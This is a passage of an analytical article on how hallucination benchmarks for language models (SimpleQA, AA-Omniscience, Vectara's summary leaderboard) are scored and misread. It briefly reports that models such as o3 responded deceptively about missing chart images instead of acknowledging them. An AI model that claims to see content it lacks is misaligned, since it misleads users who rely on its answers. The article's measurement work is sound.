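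| GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5 thinking mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | – | – | – |

Hallucination rates on PersonQA seemed to be falling steadily until April 2025. The rate was 30% for GPT-4o, 20% for o1 and, according to the news report *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025), 19% for GPT-4.5. It then rose to 33% for o3. Many articles, including Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*, reported that o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1, whose rate OpenAI now gave as 16%.

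But o3 also answered many more questions. If OpenAI divided the wrong answers by all PersonQA questions, as the table assumes, o1 attempted 63% of them and o3 attempted 92%. The share of correct answers was 12 percentage points higher for o3 than for o1, and the share of wrong answers was 17 points higher. If OpenAI instead divided the wrong answers by attempts only, the answer rates would be about 56% and 88%, so o3 answered many more questions either way. OpenAI gave the same explanation in the system card, saying that o3 makes more claims overall and therefore more accurate and more inaccurate ones. It added that more research was needed to understand the cause.

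For most purposes, o3's extra answers did more harm than good. Of the 29 additional percentage points, 12 were correct and 17 were wrong, so o1 still leads on net score, by 31 to 26. o3 is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.7 times as much harm as a right one does good. The balance was worse on SimpleQA, where correct answers rose by two points and wrong ones by seven.

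Whether the rate doubled also depends on which o1 figures are the baseline. OpenAI reported that o1 got 55% right and 20% wrong in December 2024, but 47% and 16% four months later. It explains that the comparison figures come from the latest versions of live models and may differ slightly from those published at launch. Compared with the December figures, o3's rate was 65% higher, but its extra answers look even less worthwhile, since it got 4 percentage points more right and 13 more wrong.

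OpenAI's reported SimpleQA baselines also changed. The share of wrong answers fell from 51% to 46% for o3 between April and August 2025, and from 61% to 52% for GPT-4o between December 2024 and August 2025. Comparing GPT-5 thinking with o3's April figure would suggest an 11-point drop in wrong answers, but the drop is 6 points in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports both models side by side. Comparing models within one system card is therefore much safer than comparing them across several.

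Most of the improvement reported in the GPT-5 card came from abstaining. GPT-5 thinking was only one percentage point more accurate than o3, but it abstained on 5% of the questions, while o3 answered nearly all of them. The wrong-answer share fell much more in the small models, from 75% for o4-mini to 26% for GPT-5 thinking mini. On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5's attempt rate was also about 5 percentage points lower than o3's.

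Even so, the larger GPT-5 model rarely declined to answer. It answered 40% of the SimpleQA questions incorrectly and declined only about 5%, which makes its AA hallucination rate about 89%, compared with 33% for GPT-5 thinking mini. The larger model gave far more correct answers than the mini model, but also more wrong ones.

An update to a model can also undo a small gain. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model, before and after an October update meant to improve its replies to people in distress. Accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 46% to 44%, and the share of wrong answers rose from 49% to 52%. The updated model's scores match those OpenAI reported for GPT-4o in August.

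### When the series breaks off

OpenAI reported no PersonQA results in the hallucination section of the GPT-5 system card. It kept SimpleQA there but gave more space to longer replies and to prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI repeated the conversation test for some later models. According to Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*, the share of replies with at least one major error was 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. These percentages cannot be added to the SimpleQA series because the questions and the definition of an error differ.

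By April 2026, the only hallucination test in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 used conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same kind of test, which measures whether a model makes any error in such a conversation and whether it repeats the error the user flagged. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

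This method has SimpleQA's selection problem in a stronger form, because the test includes only conversations in which an earlier model failed. If some of the flagged errors were Sol's own, Sol would tend to do worse than Astra even if the two were equally reliable. OpenAI cautions that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use, but that doesn't remove the bias from the comparison between models.

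### Longer replies and missing subjects

Short questions are a poor guide to mistakes in longer replies. The GPT-5 card also includes LongFact, which measures the share of individual claims in detailed replies that are false. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, which reprints a passage from *Nature*, gives the error rates without web access as 1.1% for GPT-4o, 1.4% for GPT-5 and 7.9% for o3. GPT-4o had the lowest rate on this test but the most wrong answers of the three on SimpleQA. One likely reason is that a long reply doesn't have to include any particular fact, whereas a SimpleQA question requires a specific one and was chosen to be difficult.

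The same model can get a fact right in a short answer and wrong in a long one, or the reverse. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 models the same factual questions, both alone and as part of a more complex request. Across 600 queries, the short and long answers often didn't match. Correct answers also tended to follow correct ones, and errors to follow errors, which a test of isolated questions cannot detect.

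SimpleQA's questions are also more obscure than most questions people ask. For the closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Google started with questions that reflect the interests of many users and required every answer to appear in Wikipedia. It then kept only the questions that were hard for models, so this test has a selection effect too. Its error rates are probably higher than users would see.

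These tests ask only about things that exist, so a model never earns a point for doubting that something is real. Haas and colleagues discuss a question about the full name of Juan Guzmán, a Colombian soccer player born in 1988. A model replied that it could find no such player and that the name might be slightly different, which would have been the best possible answer if Guzmán were invented. The original grader scored such replies inconsistently, and the revised instructions are meant to count them as abstentions.

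Models with similar SimpleQA scores can differ greatly in how often they respond deceptively when a question depends on missing content. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts and counted how often models responded deceptively instead of acknowledging that the image was missing. The rate was 87% for o3 and 9% for GPT-5 thinking, although their wrong-answer shares on SimpleQA were only six points apart. However, OpenAI had specifically trained GPT-5 thinking on requests with missing content, so the improvement may not extend to questions about people, books or products that do not exist.

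## Knowledge questions with a penalty for wrong answers

Unlike SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, gives models a reason to abstain. Its prompt encourages abstention, and its net score (the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones) penalizes wrong answers. In the first year, the best net score rose from 4.8 to 54. The rise came partly from models knowing more and partly from their abstaining more, and changes to the test may also have contributed.

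### How the questions are written and graded

For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues chose six fields, including law, health and software engineering, that together account for 44% of American wages. They divided the fields into 42 topics and collected authoritative, up-to-date sources. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 turns facts from these sources into questions with short, exact answers, then revises or discards the faulty ones. For example, one question originally asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. This could have several answers, so the agent narrowed the question to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last changed, because answering it required knowledge of one particular document instead of the subject.

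Jackson and colleagues kept the final 6,000 questions difficult by testing candidates on existing models. Like SimpleQA's selection rule, this probably handicaps the models they used, but the paper doesn't name those models, so outsiders cannot estimate by how much. The use of GPT-5 may have helped GPT-5 and its relatives, since the researchers acknowledge that the wording could suit them. Newer models get little advantage from more recent training data because fewer than 2% of the dated questions depend on information that first became public in 2025.

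The model receives each question with its topic and category, but without documents, search or other tools. The prompt asks for the answer without an explanation. It also asks the model to say clearly when it doesn't know or needs more context or tools, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

A second model then grades the reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Some of the grading rules are strict. For example, "1.5" is incorrect if the answer is version 1.5.0 of the software library NumPy. Other rules are hard to reconcile, so two competent graders could easily treat the same reply differently. If the answer key has 100 million, the grader should accept 100.2 million as correct, but if the key has 28 million, it should mark 28.1 million as only partly correct. An empty reply counts as not attempted, so a technical fault can get the same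 grade as an admission of ignorance.

### How much the instruction to abstain matters

Jackson and colleagues report results only with the instruction, so their data cannot show how many wrong answers it prevents. Two experiments on other tests give the best evidence that a prompt can change answer rates. Epoch AI's guessing-game instruction almost eliminated abstentions on SimpleQA Verified. He and colleagues' accuracy targets made abstentions much more common, though only in a model trained to follow them. Neither experiment shows what a simple request for caution does to an ordinary model that usually guesses.

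The launch results suggest that the instruction had little effect in 2025. Of the 36 models, 35 still attempted at least 65% of the questions. The exception attempted 42% and was almost certainly Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered 16% of the questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly.

Another rough check is to compare the same models' answer rates on SimpleQA Verified, which has no such instruction. The AA-Omniscience answer rates below are the sum of the correct and incorrect shares on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard in March 2026. They leave out partly correct answers, so the true rates are slightly higher.

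| Model | SimpleQA Verified, no instruction | AA-Omniscience, with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 95% | 89% |
| GPT-4o (August and November 2024 versions) | 97% | 69% and 50% |
| GPT-5 mini (high reasoning) | 40% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (without and with reasoning) | 34% | 54% and 44% |

This comparison is uncontrolled, because the questions differ and the model versions and settings may differ too. Still, if being told that abstaining is better than being wrong had a strong effect on every model, the share of questions answered should have fallen for all of them. It fell by only six or seven percentage points for o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, even though AA-Omniscience was much harder for these models. It rose for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps because the questions seemed more familiar or because the prompt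 required a bare answer.

A proper test would run the same models on the same questions with and without the instruction. It would also help explain recent improvements on the leaderboard, since a model can lower its AA hallucination rate either by recognizing better what it doesn't know or by following the request for caution more closely. A model that improved in the second way might go back to guessing when a user doesn't ask for caution.

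### The record of top scores

At launch, only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 had net scores above zero, so the other 33 models gave at least as many wrong answers as correct ones. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics.

The lead soon changed. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's model had scored 13, and by March 2026 its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had reached 33. In April, Jackson and colleagues still listed Gemini 3.1 Pro first, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 26 and GPT-5.5 with 20. By September, GPT-6 Astra led their leaderboard with 44 at its "high" reasoning setting, and Claude Fable 5.1 had 43. That one-point gap means little, because with 6,000 questions, the choice of questions alone gives a net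 score a standard error of about one point.

The table shows how successive leaders earned their scores. The wrong-answer shares are calculated from the published figures. The row for GPT-6 Astra uses its "max" setting, for which Artificial Analysis published all three other measures.

| Leader | Version of test | Net score | Accuracy | Wrong-answer share | AA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
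| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 1 | 4.8 | 36% | 31% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, as listed in March 2026 | 1 | 16 | 56% | 40% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, March 2026 | 1 | 33 | 55% | 22% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 1 | 43 | 63% | 19% | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026 | 1.1 | 54 | 58% | 5% | 11% |

Gemini 3 Pro took the lead by giving many more correct answers, although it also gave more wrong ones than Claude 4.1 Opus. Gemini 3.1 Pro then doubled the score entirely by giving fewer wrong answers. GPT-6 Astra raised it again through accuracy, which was eight percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, while its AA hallucination rate was about the same. Over the ten months, the record on version 1 rose because accuracy went from 36% to 63%. The AA hallucination rate ended slightly higher, at 51% compared with 48%, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's improvement only reversed the jump that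 had come with Gemini 3 Pro.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a net score of 42 for Google's next large model, just behind GPT-6 Astra, with only 50% accuracy and an AA hallucination rate of 15%. For every 100 questions, Argon gave 13 fewer correct answers than Astra and about 11 fewer wrong ones. It was also five points less accurate than the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. Argon may have less factual knowledge, or it may withhold uncertain answers that would sometimes have been right, and accuracy alone cannot show which.

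### Three graders and two sets of questions

The first four rows of the table use the same version of the test, but even they are not perfectly comparable. Between November 2025 and March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro's net score rose from 13 to 16, while accuracy rose from 39% to 41% for Grok 4 and GPT-5, and from 16% to 17% for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

A change of grader may explain the drift. Jackson and colleagues first used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than the three alternatives they tried. Artificial Analysis later switched to Gemini 3 Flash. A slightly more lenient grader would raise every model's accuracy a little, though corrections to the answer key could do the same. Either way, the drift is small compared with the rise from 4.8 to 44.

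In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the grader again, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. It reported that most models moved by less than a point on its overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. The index combines many tests, so a small change in it doesn't rule out a larger one on AA-Omniscience. Under the weights the company adopted in October, a model could gain five percentage points of accuracy on AA-Omniscience and rise by only half a point overall.

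The larger change came on October 27, when Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1, which halved the test to 3,000 questions. The company says it removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had previously published, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or contained errors. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

Gemini 4 Argon's results show how much the benchmark version matters. On version 1 in September, its net score was 42 and its AA hallucination rate was 15%. Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 46 and 4% for Argon on version 1.1. Its share of wrong answers had fallen from about 8% to 2%. A reader who missed the version change would conclude that Google had cut the model's errors by three-quarters in a month.

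Removing easy questions cannot explain most of that fall, since correct answers are not in the denominator of the AA hallucination rate. The grader was the same both times. The new and revised questions are a more likely cause, perhaps because many of a cautious model's few errors had been on questions with faulty answer keys. Google might also have changed the model, which it was still releasing to selected users. But GPT-6 Astra's rate only went from 51% to 50%, so no single correction would convert old scores into new ones. Most models' net scores fell on version 1.1, while Argon's and Claude Fable 5.1's rose.

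The rise in the top score from 44 to 54 therefore has no clear meaning. It is more useful to compare scores within version 1.1, where Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. Carbon's AA hallucination rate was 11%, compared with 50% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Carbon leads because it gives far fewer wrong answers, even though its accuracy is 58% and Opus 5.5's published scores imply an accuracy of about 65%.

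Abstaining can also raise a model's score in the company's overall ranking, which has included AA-Omniscience since January 2026. One minus the AA hallucination rate now contributes up to 5 of the ranking's 100 points. Carbon gains about two points over Opus 5.5 from its lower hallucination rate, while Opus 5.5 gains less than one point over Carbon from its higher accuracy. Carbon leads the ranking by only 59 to 58. Model developers thus have a commercial reason to train models to abstain on questions like these, but that training may not carry over to other kinds of questions.

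### One model at several reasoning settings

One model's scores at different levels of reasoning effort can differ as much as the scores of successive top-ranked models. The table uses the March 2026 results, with net scores calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Reasoning setting | Accuracy | AA hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Off | 29% | 90% | −35 |
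| GPT-5.1 | High | 38% | 51% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 29% | 61% | −14 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 38% | 61% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Extra high | 44% | 80% | −1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Low | 47% | 85% | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | High | 56% | 91% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | 45% | 76% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Max | 46% | 61% | 14 |
| GLM-4.6 | Off | 21% | 66% | −32 |
| GLM-4.6 | On | 27% | 95% | −42 |

More reasoning raised accuracy in every case shown, but its effect on guessing varied. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave wrong answers to a smaller share of the questions they did not answer correctly, whereas GLM-4.6, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, almost stopped abstaining. GPT-5.2 was more accurate at the extra-high reasoning setting than at medium, but it also guessed so much more that its net score hardly changed.

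A fair comparison between generations would use similar settings, but settings with the same name may not be equivalent. "High" was the top setting for Gemini 4 Argon, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 also ran at "max". The AA hallucination rate rose from 51% for GPT-5.1 at "high" to 80% for GPT-5.2 at "extra high", but only to 61% for GPT-5.2 at "medium".

### Figures that are easy to misread

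In March 2026, the highlights on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard page listed Claude 4.1 Opus as having the lowest AA hallucination rate, at 0%. Their launch announcement had listed 48% for the same model. The launch scores support the 48% figure. The model's accuracy of 36% and net score of 4.8 imply that it answered about 31.2% of the questions wrongly. Dividing that by the 64% it did not answer correctly gives about 49%, which matches 48% allowing for rounding.

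The 0% for Claude 4.1 Opus in the highlights was almost certainly a missing value. If the model had kept its accuracy and made no errors, its net score would have been 36, above the 33 of the leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The detailed tables of accuracy and hallucination rates on the same page omitted both Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus, which the highlights also listed at 0%. Another table, apparently sorted by net score, placed Claude 4.1 Opus between a model with a score of about 2 and one with −1, where a missing value treated as zero would fall.

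A real value near zero can be just as misleading. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Models that small answer few questions correctly. In March, Llama 3.2 1B had an accuracy of 7% and Gemma 3 1B had 4%. If MiniCPM5-1B answered 5% of the questions correctly, it answered about 1% incorrectly and attempted very few of the rest. Its net score would then be about 4, compared with 44 for GPT-6 Astra.

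Such a model might have learned to abstain when it doesn't know, which would be useful in a small model that can pass hard questions to a search tool. It might instead refuse nearly everything or return many empty replies. The AA hallucination rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it always needs to be read alongside accuracy. Small size alone doesn't make a model cautious. In March, Granite 4.0 1B had a rate of 94%, and Gemma 3 4B had a rate of 99%, the highest on the leaderboard.

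Conversely, a model with high accuracy can also have a high hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on version 1.1 in November 2026, at 68%, but its net score was 46, which gives the AA hallucination rate of about 69% calculated earlier. Because Artificial Analysis rounds both the accuracy and the net score, the true rate could be from 65% to 73%. Compared with Gemini 4 Carbon, Fable 5.1 gave about 10 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

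News reports add to the confusion. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) carried a headline calling Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, although Artificial Analysis had ranked it second, behind Argon. Ten days later, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that Carbon hallucinated on 4.2% of factual questions.

That article seems to contain two mistakes. The first is that it attributes Argon's rate to Carbon. The three lowest rates on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard were 4% for Argon and 11% for Carbon, both at the "high" setting, and 14% for a model called Command A+. Carbon might have a different rate at another setting, but a Carbon entry at 4.2% would have been among the three lowest. The second is that Voss described the figure as the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. In September,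 Artificial Analysis had called Argon's rate the lowest among models scoring 45 or more on its overall ranking, so Voss probably garbled that description.

The article's second mistake was to use the wrong denominator. The AA hallucination rate of 4.2% is a share of only the questions that Argon did not answer correctly. Those were 52% of the test, so Argon gave wrong answers to about 2.2% of all questions, roughly half of what the article implied. Carbon's share of wrong answers happens to be about 4.6%, close to the headline figure, so readers would have got a reasonable idea of how often Carbon was wrong on this test. They would not have learned that when Carbon lacked the answer, it gave a wrong one 11% of the time, nearly three times as often as Argon.

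Voss made the same mistake with xAI's Grok, reporting that it hallucinated on roughly 22% of questions. One version of Grok 4.20 had an AA hallucination rate of 22% in April. If that version answered 40% of the questions correctly, for example, it was wrong on only about 13%.

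## Summaries checked against a source text

The lowest summary hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard rose from 0.6% in August 2025 to 3.3% three months later because Vectara switched to harder articles and rewrote the prompt, not because models had become worse. About a year earlier, Vectara had also replaced the detector that grades the summaries, which roughly doubled some models' rates and nearly halved others'.

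### How Vectara scores a summary

Vectara gives the model one article at a time and asks for a summary. Its detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), scores the summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. A summary with one invented price therefore counts as much as a summary with ten.

Vectara's *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, which launched the leaderboard in November 2023, gives examples of what the detector caught. One article reported that police had found plants in "an elaborate grow house" near Ashbourne. The summary by Google's PaLM described them as cannabis plants worth an estimated £100,000. Cannabis was a reasonable guess, but nothing in the article supported the price. Another article described the actor Mark Wahlberg as a fan of the boxer Manny Pacquiao, but a model's summary described Pacquiao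 as a fan of Wahlberg.

A model could get a perfect score by copying the article. Vectara acknowledges this and says that it measures only consistency and that users should test summary quality separately.

### How refusals lower the rate

The hallucination rate is calculated only from the articles a model summarizes, so a model can lower its rate by refusing the articles on which it would have made the most mistakes. In this invented example, three equally reliable models each receive 800 easy articles and 200 hard ones. Each hallucinates in 2% of its summaries of easy articles and 30% of those of hard ones. Model A summarizes every article, Model B refuses 100 of the hard ones, and Model C refuses 50 of the hard ones.

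| Model | Summaries | Hallucinated summaries | Answer rate | Summary hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 76 | 100% | 7.6% |
| B | 900 | 46 | 90% | 5.1% |
| C | 950 | 61 | 95% | 6.4% |

The original leaderboard had a safeguard against this. According to Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, the page that held the results until the 2025 change, the company scored models only on articles that every model had summarized, which left 831 out of 1,000. Under that rule, A and B would tie at 5.1% if they were the only two models, because neither would be scored on the 100 articles that B refused. But a single model that refused too readily could remove articles from every model's test. Many of the refusals came from content filters triggered by particular words in ordinary news stories.

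Since November 2025, Vectara has calculated each model's hallucination rate on only the articles that model summarized. At launch, its chart of the 25 best models included only those that answered at least 95% of the time. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since model C would qualify and still gain more than a percentage point. The effect could be larger at the top of the table. If a model with a 95% answer rate and a 3.3% hallucination rate had summarized the articles it refused and hallucinated on all of them, its rate would be 8.1%.

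### How a new detector changed old scores

The first detector, HHEM-1.0, could process only 512 tokens (pieces of words) at a time. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper by Vectara and university researchers, reports that a quarter of the original articles had more than about 424 words, which is roughly 565 tokens before adding the summary. If the detector cut off the end of a long article, it would have marked true statements from that part as unsupported.

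In April 2024, Vectara announced HHEM-2.0, which removed the limit. It then announced HHEM-2.1 and used it to rank all the models again. Vectara illustrates the improvement with a summary of a short passage about the film *Boyhood*. The summary named a director and a writer, though the passage mentioned neither. HHEM-1.0 gave the summary 0.98, almost a perfect score, and HHEM-2.1 gave it 0.26.

The new detector gave different hallucination rates for models that had not changed. The six models below have the same answer rate and average summary length in both tables, to one decimal place, so Vectara almost certainly graded the same summaries twice.

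| Model | HHEM-1.0, November 2023 | HHEM-2.1, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| Claude 2 | 8.5% | 17.4% |

Some of the difference may come from changes in the set of shared articles, which could shrink as more models joined. But a smaller set would not easily explain why Claude 2's rate doubled while GPT-4's fell by 40%.

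Combining the two tables distorts the trend between generations, overstating the improvement for OpenAI and understating it for Anthropic. GPT-4o's rate in August 2025 was 1.5%, which is half of GPT-4's original 3.0% but only two or three summaries out of 831 below GPT-4's regraded 1.8%. Claude 4 Opus, at 4.8%, seems to have cut Claude 2's rate by a little under half if one uses the 2023 figure, and by almost three-quarters if one uses the regraded one.

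### The new articles of November 2025

By August 2025 the original test could no longer separate the best models. Finix-S1-32B, from the Chinese company Ant Group, had the lowest hallucination rate at 0.6%, followed by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at 0.7%. On 831 articles, those rates amount to five and six hallucinated summaries.

Vectara gave this clustering as one reason for starting again with 7,731 new articles. The old articles were mostly news stories, with a median length of about 217 words. The new ones are up to 32,000 tokens long and cover ten fields, including law, medicine and finance. Vectara classes about half of them as high-complexity, such as a passage from a chip's manual on which pins determine how the device starts up. As Vectara expected, models hallucinated more on complex articles, and generally more on longer ones.

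The prompt changed too. The old one instructed the model to stick to the passage and write a concise summary of its core information. The new one also forbids inference and outside knowledge, instructs the model to keep the passage's tone, and limits the summary to 20% of the original length. That limit would allow 43 words for an article of the old median length, but most models on the old leaderboard averaged 60 to 120. The new prompt also gives the model a sentence to use when the text is unreadable or insufficient, which is a narrower option to abstain than the one in AA-Omniscience.

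Several models appear both in the August table and in Vectara's November announcement:

| Model | Old articles, August 2025 | New articles, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high reasoning), 4.9% (minimal) | over 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% | over 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 13.6% |

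Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models, had the lowest hallucination rate on the new articles, although its rate had risen slightly. It had ranked well below GPT-5 at high reasoning and gpt-oss-120b in the old table, but their rates rose far more. The new test is therefore more than a harder version of the old one, and no single factor would convert old rates into new ones. Vectara changed the articles, the prompt and the treatment of refusals at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from these figures which change raised GPT-5's rate most.

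The larger sample makes small differences more meaningful. With more than 7,700 articles, a rate of 3.3% has a standard error of only about 0.2 percentage points from the choice of articles, so that choice doesn't explain Gemini 3 Pro's much higher rate of 13.6%. Whether that many of its summaries really contained hallucinations depends on the detector's accuracy.

Vectara has kept updating the new leaderboard. By May 2026, it was using a version of the detector called HHEM-2.3, according to *hallucination-leaderboard*, a description of the project by the software agency DEV.co. A chart that combines results from 2025 and 2026 therefore needs to show which version of the detector graded each model, even though the articles are from the same set.

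### Longer summaries and reasoning models

A longer summary gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If each statement independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported, a summary with five statements has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one error, and one with 20 has an 18% chance. A model that writes longer summaries could therefore have a higher hallucination rate than one that writes shorter summaries, even if their individual statements were equally reliable.

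In Vectara's first results, PaLM's chat version wrote 221 words on average and hallucinated in 27.2% of its summaries, while the ordinary version wrote 36 words and hallucinated in 12.1%. Given a single sentence describing Veeru Devgan as an Indian choreographer and film director, the chat version added his relatives, his number of films and the titles of two films he had supposedly directed, and some of these details were wrong.

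Across the August 2025 table, though, summary length explains little of the difference in hallucination rates. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, hallucinated in 14.3% of its summaries, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before replying. Yet R1's summaries were shorter, averaging 77 words to V3's 88. A later version of R1 averaged 139 words but hallucinated in only 7.7% of its summaries. Google's old Flan-T5-large averaged 21 words and hallucinated in 18.3%.

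Another explanation is that reasoning itself leads models to add inferences. Most of the evidence for this comes from comparing different models. R1 did much worse than V3 in *DeepSeek R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek V3*, for which Vectara graded their summaries with HHEM and a panel of three language models. On the new articles, all the reasoning models Vectara singled out had rates above 10%. However, these models also differ from the leaders in many other ways.

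Comparing one model at several settings is more informative, and here the August table gives no consistent support to the idea:

- GPT-5 hallucinated less with high reasoning (1.4%) than with minimal reasoning (4.9%).
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same rate with reasoning (4.5%) as without it (4.4%).
- o4-mini's rate was 6.8% at low reasoning, 4.6% at the default setting and 5.1% at high.

These results all come from short articles and a prompt that did not explicitly forbid inference. Reasoning might do more harm on long technical texts, or when the model is explicitly told not to infer. Testing that would require running the same model on the new articles with reasoning on and off, and comparing summaries of similar length.

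Vectara doubted that reasoning was the main cause of R1's high rate. Its *Why does DeepSeek R1 hallucinate so much* proposes that the model was "overhelping", or adding true information that the article did not contain. One article said only that two named people hosted a show called *Weekly Idol*, and R1 called it a South Korean television show. That is correct, and many readers would welcome it, but the leaderboard's rules count it as a hallucination. This explanation fits the examples better than the claim that R1 reasons too much. It would also mean that part of R1's 14.3% consists of true additions that broke the rules, not false statements.

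### How well the detectors agree with people

In their paper, Vectara and its university partners tested HHEM on four collections of summaries that people had already labeled. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that the detector catches and the share of faithful summaries that it passes. Random guessing would give 50%.

When judging whole summaries, the freely available version of HHEM-2.1 had a balanced accuracy of 77% on AggreFact, whose summaries come from models older than ChatGPT. Its balanced accuracy was lower on sets that use newer models: 64% on RAGTruth, 69% on TofuEval, and 53% on FaithBench, which contains 750 summaries by ten models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. General language models used as judges did better on average, but none exceeded 78% across the four sets.

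HHEM would do better on ordinary articles than it does on FaithBench, which uses 75 articles from Vectara's original leaderboard on which several detectors, including HHEM, often disagreed. Still, the type of mistake matters for reading the leaderboard, and on these articles far more of HHEM's mistakes were missed hallucinations than false alarms. Its two published FaithBench scores (balanced accuracy and the average of its F-scores for hallucinated and faithful summaries) together imply that it caught only about 8% of the clearly hallucinated summaries and wrongly flagged 2% or 3% of the faithful ones.

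The second grader, FaithJudge, uses OpenAI's o3-mini to judge each summary. Before judging, it reads other models' summaries of the same article, in which people have marked the hallucinations. On FaithBench, its balanced accuracy was 84%. It caught 322 of 396 clearly hallucinated summaries and passed 176 of 203 faithful ones. People had also labeled some additions as benign, like "South Korean" in the *Weekly Idol* example, or as questionable. Counting both types as hallucinations lowered balanced accuracy to 78%, partly because FaithJudge passed most of the benign additions. Human annotators often disagreed about these cases too.

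FaithJudge's results suggest that the very low rates on the old leaderboard were underestimates. FaithJudge found hallucinations in 21 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's summaries of 72 FaithBench articles. Those articles came from the leaderboard's original 1,000, so even if none of the model's other summaries contained hallucinations, its rate on the full set would be 2.1%, three times the published 0.7%. After correcting for FaithJudge's error rates, it would still be about 1.7%.

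The order of the models also changes. Of the 45 possible pairs among FaithBench's ten models, Vectara's original leaderboard ranked 16 in the opposite order from the human labels, while FaithJudge reversed only six. Some of the leaderboard's differences may arise because it used all the articles, while the human ranking used only the difficult ones.

The next table compares nine models on both leaderboards. FaithJudge's rates also cover answers to questions and descriptions of businesses written from structured data, so the order of the models matters more than the rates themselves. The figures for GPT-4.1 and R1-0528, the later version of R1, come from a poster for the same paper.

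| Model | HHEM-2.1, old articles | FaithJudge, mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4.5 | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.9% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.0% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.0% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 7.7% | 9.8% |

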